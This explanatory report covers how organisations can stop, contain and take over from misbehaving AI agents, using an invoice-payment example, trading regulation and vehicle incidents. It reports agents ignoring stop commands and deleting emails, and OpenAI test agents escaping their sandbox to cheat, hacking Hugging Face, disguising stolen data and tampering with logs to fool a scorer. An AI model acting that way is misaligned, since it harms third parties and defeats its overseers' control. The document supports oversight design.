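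The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends using several of these controls together. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* connects the advice with a government-backed safety assessment in July, in which researchers counted 19 instances, across ten test runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had separately warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

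Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of the advice. The NCSC advises organisations to run agents inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, and to refuse network connections by default where possible. Organisations should also be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once. This may take more than stopping the agent's process, so the NCSC recommends controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and the infrastructure running its model. The advice isn't binding, but it addresses the main weakness of ending a process, which is that other processes may keep running.

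For the invoice agent, the bank is the best place to act first, because money leaves from there and the bank can refuse a payment whatever state the agent's program is in. The company still has to deal with the other places afterwards.

### Stop features in deployed agents

Many companies buy ready-made agents and depend on whatever stop the maker built in. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found none for four others that run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users little opportunity to intervene once the agent had started on a request.

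Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployed agent altogether. This makes both needless stops and late stops more likely. If halting the invoice agent also halts the agents that answer customers, the company interrupts customer service needlessly, and staff who know this may wait too long before using the control.

The index covers products as they stood at the end of 2025. Its researchers relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The index may therefore omit stop controls that exist or include ones that fail. A buyer can check a particular product by trying its stop control before giving the agent access to anything valuable.

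Past incidents also suggest that the technical means to stop a system are often missing. Perez analysed about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have intervened but didn't, the obstacle for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring was mostly a lack of legal authority. For physical and agentic systems, it was mostly a lack of technical capacity. Perez used two language models to classify the incidents, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

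### Commands to the agent and controls outside it

Telling an agent to stop would be the easiest way to stop it, but this may not work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. According to her posts on X, she had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without asking. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end its processes.

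Yue blamed the size of the real inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding program condenses older text when space runs out. She thought the condensed version had dropped her instruction to wait for approval, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside. Turner reports that the NCSC also warns that an agent may lose important constraints when a program compresses its context. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions and tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

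Losing the original instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why the messages from the phone failed to stop them. For such a message to work, the surrounding program has to pass it to the model, which may not happen until a series of actions has finished. The model then has to put the message ahead of the task and include no further deletions in its next output. Yue's posts don't show which of these steps failed. Ending the processes on the computer worked because it didn't depend on any of them.

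A stop command sent as a message may be ignored, as one owner's was, and it may also come from an impostor. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A bank or a cloud service can require proof of identity before it accepts an order to revoke a credential, and it can carry out the order without the agent's cooperation. This advantage over a message would matter even more with a system that resisted being stopped.

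When a user types "stop" into a chat window, the interface can hide whether the command reaches the model. Some programs could treat the word as a signal and end the process themselves without passing it on, which makes it a control outside the model. Others would pass it to the model as ordinary text, which makes it a request. Before relying on the command, a deployer should find out which kind it has and test it while the agent is busy.

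Asking the agent to stop can still be useful. If the invoice agent is working properly and only needs to pause for maintenance, the company could order a category 1 stop and have the bank refuse the agent's credential sixty seconds later. If the agent complies, the books are left in order. If it doesn't, it can make at most two more payments before the bank cuts it off. If the agent is already paying the wrong people, the bank should refuse its credential immediately.

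### A complete stop of the invoice agent

At ten in the morning, the company decides to stop the agent because it is sending money to the wrong accounts. Stopping it completely takes seven steps.

1. Close the intake by sending new invoices to a mailbox that the agent cannot read, and put its existing queue on hold.
2. Revoke its credentials at the bank, the email provider and the ledger, including any temporary passes.
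3. Block every feature that could restart the agent.
4. End all its processes, including helper agents, and cancel its scheduled jobs.
5. Cancel the payments that the bank has not yet completed, and trace the rest.
6. Copy the logs to a place where neither the agent nor a routine clean-up can change them.
7. Confirm from outside the agent that all activity has ceased.

The order of these steps matters. If sixty invoices are already in the queue, closing the intake alone doesn't prevent another payment, so the company has to revoke the agent's credentials immediately afterward. It has to block restarts before ending the processes because a supervising program might otherwise restart the agent within seconds. Once the bank refuses the credential, the company can usually take a minute to save what the agent's process holds in memory, which would be lost when the process ends. Taking that minute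 earlier would be a mistake because the agent could still send money.

Pending payments are the most urgent remaining problem. The bank takes ten minutes to process each instruction, so twenty are still pending when it revokes the credential at 10:01. By 10:05 eight of them have gone through, leaving twelve, worth £6,000, that the bank might still stop. By 10:11 nothing is left to cancel. One person should therefore telephone the bank while another deals with the processes. Afterwards, the staff have to check every instruction against the bank's records and mark it as cancelled, completed or unknown. Recovering a completed payment usually depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank.

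European law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a control over in-flight actions. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), such a firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, it might have to cancel every order to be sure of catching the faulty ones. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the article as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes.

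*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority, allows the firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one physical button, provided that a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. The trading venue has a second control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires it to be able to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to do so. It must also be able to cancel erroneous duplicates and orders affected by an official suspension.

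This requirement is much more precise than a general duty to provide a stop button. Firms must also test their trading systems and these controls every year, with twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. But kill functionality covers only unexecuted orders, so it can't reverse a completed trade. Cancelling existing orders also doesn't prevent a faulty algorithm from sending more. The regulation addresses that separately, by requiring the firm's testing methods to ensure that someone can switch the algorithm off where necessary.

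The invoice company has no such duty towards its bank, but it could copy the arrangement. It would need an agreed way to ask the bank to cancel the agent's pending payments, and a label on each payment the agent sends. If the agent shares a login with the clerks, the bank can't tell their payments apart, and revoking the login would stop the clerks from taking over the work. The NCSC recommends giving every agent its own identity, separate from those of human users.

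The NCSC also advises organisations to protect their logs and, where possible, prevent any changes to them. These logs include the agent's transcripts and records of access, network traffic and any intermediary through which the agent connects. A process that automatically deletes logs after a week could destroy the evidence of an error that began eight days ago, so the company should suspend such processes as part of the stop.

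The last step is easy to get wrong because an agent that has stopped looks the same on the monitoring screen as one that has lost its connection to it. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard may suggest that a problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The company should ask the bank for a list of new instructions, check that the email account has sent nothing, and try the old credential on each service to confirm that it no longer works. It should repeat these checks after the next scheduled payment run. The checks are necessary even if the agent reports that it has stopped.

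Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an organisation gives agents access to its systems. Testers order an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach those systems. They should repeat the drill with several agents working together. In a test at OpenAI in July, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages through an unauthorised board, so testing them one at a time might have missed what they could do together. The invoice company could run its drill with payments of £1 to its own account.

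The hardest part of a stop to arrange in advance may be finding someone who is available and allowed to start it. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends. He says someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

### How Knight Capital, Cruise and Waymo reached the wrong state

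A company can complete all seven steps and still leave things in a bad state. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, did worse on 1 August 2012 by trying to repair a faulty trading program that was still running. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Staff had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a marker that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. When marked orders reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg. An earlier change had disabled its check for whether an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

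While looking for a fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. As a result, new orders triggered the old function on those servers as well as on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the program made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC found that the firm had no adequate procedures to guide its staff through such an incident.

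Removing the new code restored an earlier version, which contained the fault. Rolling back is often a sensible response to a bad update, and Knight's staff could not have been expected to work out within minutes that the older code was at fault. But they could have contained the problem without a diagnosis by disconnecting all eight servers from the market, and left the repair for later.

Even an immediate disconnection would not have put Knight in a safe state, because it already held large positions it had never meant to take, including about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. The value of these positions could change every second. European-style kill functionality would have cancelled the remaining orders but left the positions untouched. A trading firm therefore also needs a plan for selling or hedging what a faulty program has bought, and people or systems that don't share the fault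 to carry it out.

In the Cruise accident of 2 October 2023, the system's planned safe state was wrong for the circumstances. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles an hour, before stopping again.

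Cruise later explained in a recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic after a minor side impact can protect the passengers and other drivers, but this time a person was under the car. The taxi was close to a safe state when it first stopped, and its programmed move out of traffic injured the person further. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

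The accident shows the danger of automatic cleanup. If the invoice company's program responded to every emergency stop by reversing the last twenty payments, it would be making twenty more transactions based on records that might be wrong. It could take money back from genuine firms or send a refund to a fraudster. After a stop for unsafe behaviour, it is usually better to freeze everything until a person has checked what happened, unless the freeze itself would cause harm.

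Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, encountered such a case on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left a large part of San Francisco without traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests had caused delays. Some cars stood still long enough to add to the congestion.

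Asking for help at a confusing junction is cautious for one car but not for many at once, because each waits longer for an answer and together they obstruct the streets, perhaps including an ambulance's route. Perez finds the same problem on railways, where halting one train affects others across the network. Designers who test one vehicle at a time could easily overlook this problem.

Waymo paused its service that evening. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This worked better than leaving them where they had stopped, but the cars had to keep driving, which was reasonable only because nothing suggested that their driving was at fault. Waymo also said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, though it removes some human checks in unusual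 conditions.

### Choosing between an immediate halt, an ordered wind-down and reduced operation

An immediate halt is right when the next action could do serious harm that is difficult to reverse, and when whatever the system controls will stay safe without it. Yue's inbox met both conditions, because the agent was destroying messages and an inbox can safely go unsorted for an afternoon. The invoice agent also meets them if it is paying a fraudster. Each further payment may lose £500 for good, while an abrupt halt will at worst leave a payment missing from the ledger, and a clerk can find that payment in the bank's records.

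An ordered wind-down takes longer than an immediate halt, but suits systems that would leave a hazard behind if they simply stopped. ESMA mentions "adequate and gradual procedures" for withdrawing orders, to limit the risk of disorderly market conditions, although it also expects a firm to be able to withdraw all of them at once. Waymo's cars needed a wind-down because a stationary car can be an obstacle. The system usually has to carry out its own wind-down, which is a problem if its judgement has failed. People or separate controls then have to do it instead, and if neither is available, an immediate halt may do less harm.

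Any wind-down also needs a time limit that the system can't extend, such as the invoice agent's sixty seconds. If a more complicated system takes an hour to wind down, the deployer should estimate how much damage could occur in that hour before allowing it.

Reduced operation keeps the useful part of a system running and removes the part that can do harm. It is right when the deployer has good reason to believe the fault is confined to the removed part, or when a person can check the results. For example, the company could withdraw the invoice agent's permission to pay and have a clerk approve each payment. If the agent had misread bank details, the clerk would have to compare them with an independent record, because approving the agent's own summary would repeat the error.

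This arrangement can fail as Waymo's did, if requests exceed what the staff can handle. The agent processes 120 invoices an hour. If a proper check takes three minutes, one clerk can approve twenty an hour, and the backlog grows by a hundred every hour. The clerk will feel pressure to approve payments without reading them. The company would need six clerks to keep up, or it could limit the agent to twenty invoices an hour and pay the most urgent bills first.

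## The information and time a person needs to take over

An accounts clerk who can revoke the invoice agent's bank credential, block its restarts and telephone the bank may still be unable to take over its work. The clerk first has to notice that something is wrong, then find out which payments have gone out and which bills remain. This takes time, and the agent keeps paying out £1,000 a minute until someone halts it.

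### Four conditions of effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or the consequences of its actions. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to use that power well. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), this includes knowing the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Self-control is the ability to stay focused on the task and act deliberately, and having fitting intentions means being willing to make the effort.

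Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four conditions. An accident that Perez recounts shows that power alone may not be enough. On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Every rider had the power to stop the escalator, and two were willing enough to help that they briefly pulled at him. They probably didn't know there was a button, or didn't know that pressing it would help.

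The definition sets no minimum for knowledge or power, and Sterz and colleagues accept that how much is enough varies with context. Someone who oversees an agent that sorts press cuttings needs less of both than someone who oversees one that handles payments.

The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. How knowledgeable they felt may differ from how much they knew, but a clerk who can only click "approve" has little reason to study an invoice closely.

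### What the person needs to know

For a person who may have to take over from an agent, epistemic access means having seven pieces of information, each specific enough to put on a screen or a checklist. The person needs only some of them to press stop.

| What the clerk needs to know | Where to find it without relying on the agent | To press stop | To carry on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company told the agent to do | A saved copy of its instructions, permissions and limits | Not needed | Needed, to tell a wrong payment from an unusual but authorised one |
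| What the agent has done | The bank's records, compared with the ledger | The last few payments at most | Every payment since the fault began |
| What is in flight | The bank's list of pending instructions | Not needed | Needed within minutes, while the bank can still cancel |
| What the agent can still reach | The company's list of credentials, helper agents and scheduled jobs | Which control cuts off the payments | Every other route |
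| What is abnormal | Alerts based on the bank's data, or complaints from unpaid firms | Needed | Needed, with the cause if anyone has found it |
| What the safe state is | A plan written in advance | Whether an immediate halt could hurt anyone | Every condition that has to hold |
| What the next person must do by hand | The unpaid invoices, sorted by due date | Not needed | Needed |

To press stop, the clerk has to know that something is wrong, that an immediate halt is safe, and which control to use. The safety of halting and the right control are the same in most incidents, so the company can print them on a card beside the screen. The clerk then only has to find out during the incident that something is wrong.

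A person needs much more information to carry on an agent's work than to stop it. Suppose a company has agreed to pay a builder £6,000 in twelve monthly instalments and has put this in the agent's instructions. A clerk who takes over and sees only the invoice will pay the full amount. The clerk also can't safely pay any bill until someone has checked whether the agent has already paid it, perhaps to the wrong account.

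The surrounding program can save all this in a handover record, stored somewhere else, every few minutes. This is safer than asking the agent for a summary, which would be quickest but may be wrong or never arrive. If the program saves a record every five minutes, the latest one will be missing at most ten payments, which the clerk can find at the bank.

### What each minute costs

The loss from a misbehaving agent depends on how fast it does harm and how long people take to halt it:

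loss = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to halt) + in-flight loss

The time a takeover takes is measured from the first harm. Suppose the invoice agent is sending every payment to the wrong account, and the first payment leaves the company's bank at 9:30. A clerk notices at 9:45 and spends ten minutes working out what is happening. A manager then takes five minutes to decide, and revoking the credential takes one minute. By 10:01 the company has lost £31,000. Another twenty payments, worth £10,000, are still being processed, and if the bank can't cancel them the total loss is £41,000.

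The first wrong payment went through at 9:30. The bank takes ten minutes to process an instruction, so the agent sent that instruction at 9:20. A total counted from 9:20 already includes the payments the bank was still processing, so adding them separately would count £10,000 twice.

The company can use the formula to compare improvements before it pays for any of them.

| Change | What it does to the calculation | Money saved |
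|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault in half the time | Removes 7.5 minutes | £7,500 |
| Understand it in half the time | Removes 5 minutes | £5,000 |
| Install an instant stop button | Removes 1 minute | £1,000 |
| Reach the bank by 10:05 and cancel what is still pending | Recovers 12 of the 20 payments in flight | £6,000 |
| Halt on suspicion and investigate afterwards | Removes 15 minutes | £15,000 |
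| Run the agent at half speed | Halves the rate of harm and the payments in flight | £20,500 |

The instant button, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", saves the least. Halting takes only one of the thirty-one minutes, so making it instant would save at most £1,000.

Halting on suspicion saves much more money because the investigation happens after payments have stopped. This is possible because pressing stop requires so little information. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the company has paid thirty invoices fifteen minutes late, though needlessly stopping a more hazardous system could have far worse consequences.

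Running the agent at half speed saves the most in this example, but the agent then needs sixteen hours to do eight hours' work. Some of those hours would fall when nobody is in the office, so staff would probably take longer to notice a problem. The company could instead keep the normal speed and limit how much money the agent can send to accounts it has never paid before.

The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady and visible rate. If only one payment in twenty goes to the wrong account, the agent loses £50 a minute, but the clerk might take an eight-hour day to notice. With the other times unchanged, the loss is £24,800, plus one misdirected payment of £500 in flight. The slower fault would cost more than half as much as the obvious one, and nearly all of the loss would come from slow detection. The formula also helps little with a single destructive act, such as the nine-second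 deletion at PocketOS.

### Why people who supervise automation are slow to take over

Ten minutes may be too little time for a clerk to understand the problem, particularly one who has barely looked at the agent for weeks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and handle the rest. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on coding agents, summarises her argument that a system that usually runs smoothly gives its operators few chances to practise the work or follow what is happening. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest.

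Bainbridge also noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. At £1,000 a minute, the invoice company would lose £15,000 to £30,000 if its clerk took that long before halting the agent, which is another reason to halt it before working out what it is doing.

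Experiments support the concern about monitoring. According to the same essay, Norman Mackworth found between 1948 and 1950 that people watching for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within the first half hour. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, participants with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while participants without an aid missed 3%. The aid made people less likely to check the instruments themselves.

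The essay also cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disengaged cleanly, but the pilots, who lacked practice in flying by hand and did not understand the aircraft's situation, responded wrongly. All 228 people on board died. The crash also had other causes, including faulty speed readings.

Automated driving offers the most direct measurements of takeover. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. A sound or vibration worked better than a visual warning alone. The invoice company can easily apply this last finding by having an alert ring the clerk's telephone as well as change the colour of a box on a screen.

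These studies usually measure the time until a driver first brakes or steers, which is typically a few seconds. Regaining proper control takes longer. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control. Pressing stop is likewise quicker than carrying on the work, although paying bills and steering a car are otherwise very different tasks.

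UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, gives the driver time to respond. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

Ten seconds would be far too short for the clerk. A driver who looks up can see the road, the other cars and the bend ahead, but the clerk has to work out what is happening from the bank, the ledger and the invoice queue. The rule also depends on the car driving competently while it waits, and an agent that is misdirecting payments can't be relied on to work properly in the meantime.

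Practice should help in both settings. Once a month, the company could switch the agent off and have its clerks pay one morning's bills by hand, starting from the handover record. The exercise would show how long a takeover takes and whether the record is missing anything.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Requiring a person to approve every action seems to avoid late detection, because the person sees each mistake before it happens. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people use this approval in Claude Code, its coding agent.

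The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

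That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted in time or stopped the right things. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. A clerk who approved every payment by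 the invoice agent would reach fifty prompts in twenty-five minutes.

Anthropic also tested the commands on its auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943 and let 110 dangerous commands through.

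Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers were also probably less careful than they would have been at work, because they were using a test environment where nothing they cared about was at risk. On the other hand, most prompts in real use are harmless, which gives people even less reason to read them. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals must be correct, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it is consistent with the experiment.

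Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety checks had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting a longer task. Some may only have wanted a different design, but they were evidently reading the plans. The invoice company could likewise show a clerk the day's payments as one list each morning, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, so that the clerk makes one considered decision instead of 960 quick ones.

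After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval if it can't make progress. As Bainbridge would have predicted, the person gets the task back at a difficult moment, after a period when they had little need to follow it. A list of the blocked actions and the reasons for blocking them would help them more than another prompt with an "approve" button.

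### How two companies detected and traced the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and left their isolated environment to look for ways to cheat. Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know where it came from, and OpenAI, which could have shut the agents down, did not know they were attacking anyone.

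Published accounts date the attack differently, partly because they count different events. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, including preparations outside the company, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 on 11 July.

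| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that no stop is needed |
| 5 July | | Responders find a serious compromise of an internal service, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data | |
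| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action takes place, after staff have cut network access | |
| 16 July | The company discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
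| 20 July | The company confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and make contact |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Their three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a report of the same title, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) give the period under review as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's version of the report gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end six days before OpenAI's alert, so the account of how OpenAI noticed and halted its agents comes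 mainly from the company's own report.

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. These accounts are consistent if the correlation came late. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

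Hugging Face's staff could halt the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, by cutting network access, closing the flaws and replacing the credentials. They needed much more information to return to normal operation, because they had to establish what the agents had done and what the agents could still reach. The company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it says would usually take days.

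Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own machines for this analysis, because commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests to examine the attack commands. The agents had also disguised their traffic. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding. Replacing only the credentials found in the first search would have left most of the stolen ones usable.

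By contrast, OpenAI controlled the agents, and some of its staff had seen warning signs, but they did not know about the attack. Responders investigating the alert of 27 June had found that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. After the more serious compromise on 5 July, OpenAI writes, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and the significance of its messages.

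Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A stop on 27 June would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since the company took the compromised service offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later. OpenAI would have needed to investigate the agents' behaviour as well as repair the service.

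OpenAI had another chance on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face to ask about its own data. Hugging Face had announced the day before that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, apparently using software built for security research. OpenAI had been running agents on security tests that same week, and could have searched its records for traffic to Hugging Face. The reason to search is easier to see in retrospect, because many organisations run such software. Even so, any developer that tests such agents could routinely search its records after a report of an attack by an unknown AI system.

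The alert that finally led to a stop concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and responders began stopping the runs five hours and thirty-four minutes after it. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from a store of credentials at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. A halt within an hour of the alert would have come before all three, provided it covered every run involved.

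The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. During its investigation, Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It took almost a week after the attack ended to bring the two sets of records together.

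The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment to 20 July, but the detailed timeline shows responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July. The later date fits the wider measures, such as blocking ExploitGym altogether and cutting the test environment's network access. Halting every copy of the model took longer. Staff reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version it had since found.

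Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs that its graders or monitors saw, and little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Responders would have had a much harder job if the agents had been able to alter those records.

OpenAI's software for monitoring the models' written reasoning should now notify staff within thirty minutes of flagging worrying activity, and the most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If the responders can't establish within thirty minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims, based on its own retrospective analysis, that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert is only useful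 if someone acts on it, and on 27 June no one did. The rule to pause when in doubt is therefore at least as important as the faster notification.

The same time limits would be too long for the invoice agent. If the company allowed half an hour to notify someone and another half hour to investigate, it could lose £60,000 before anyone had to act. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. The invoice company could use a simpler safeguard and have the bank hold all the agent's payments if no clerk responds to an alert within two minutes.

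## Who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when the system may restart

An alert rarely proves that an agent is misbehaving. The clerk who receives one has to decide whether it justifies halting the company's payments, and may not be sure they have the authority to decide. How much evidence the clerk needs depends on how much harm would come from halting payments needlessly and how much from letting a misbehaving agent continue.

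### How sure a person has to be

Let p be the probability that the agent is behaving unsafely. C is the cost of a needless stop, and H is the harm that a justified stop averts, less the cost of the stop itself. If the clerk stops the agent, the stop is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If the clerk leaves it running, the expected loss is p × H. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

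p × H > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless stop costs the invoice company £20,000 in overtime, late fees and lost discounts. If the agent is sending every payment to the wrong account and nobody stops it, the first unpaid firms might complain after two working days, by which time the company would have lost close to £1,000,000. The clerk should therefore stop the agent if the chance that it is misdirecting payments is above £20,000 divided by £1,020,000, or about 2%.

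Both figures are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the harm were half as great, the threshold would still be below 4%.

A lighter stop needs even less evidence. Pausing the agent for fifteen minutes while someone telephones the bank might cost £50 of a clerk's time. If the agent is misdirecting payments, the pause saves £15,000, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of misdirection exceeds about one in 300. In a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can cause an accident, C is much larger, so the operator needs stronger evidence.

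### False alarms and the willingness to act

Suppose the agent behaves unsafely on one working day in 1,000. The company's alarm goes off on 99% of unsafe days, but also on 2% of safe ones. Over 100,000 working days, perhaps across many companies with the same agent, the results would look like this.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe days | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe days | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
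| All days | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

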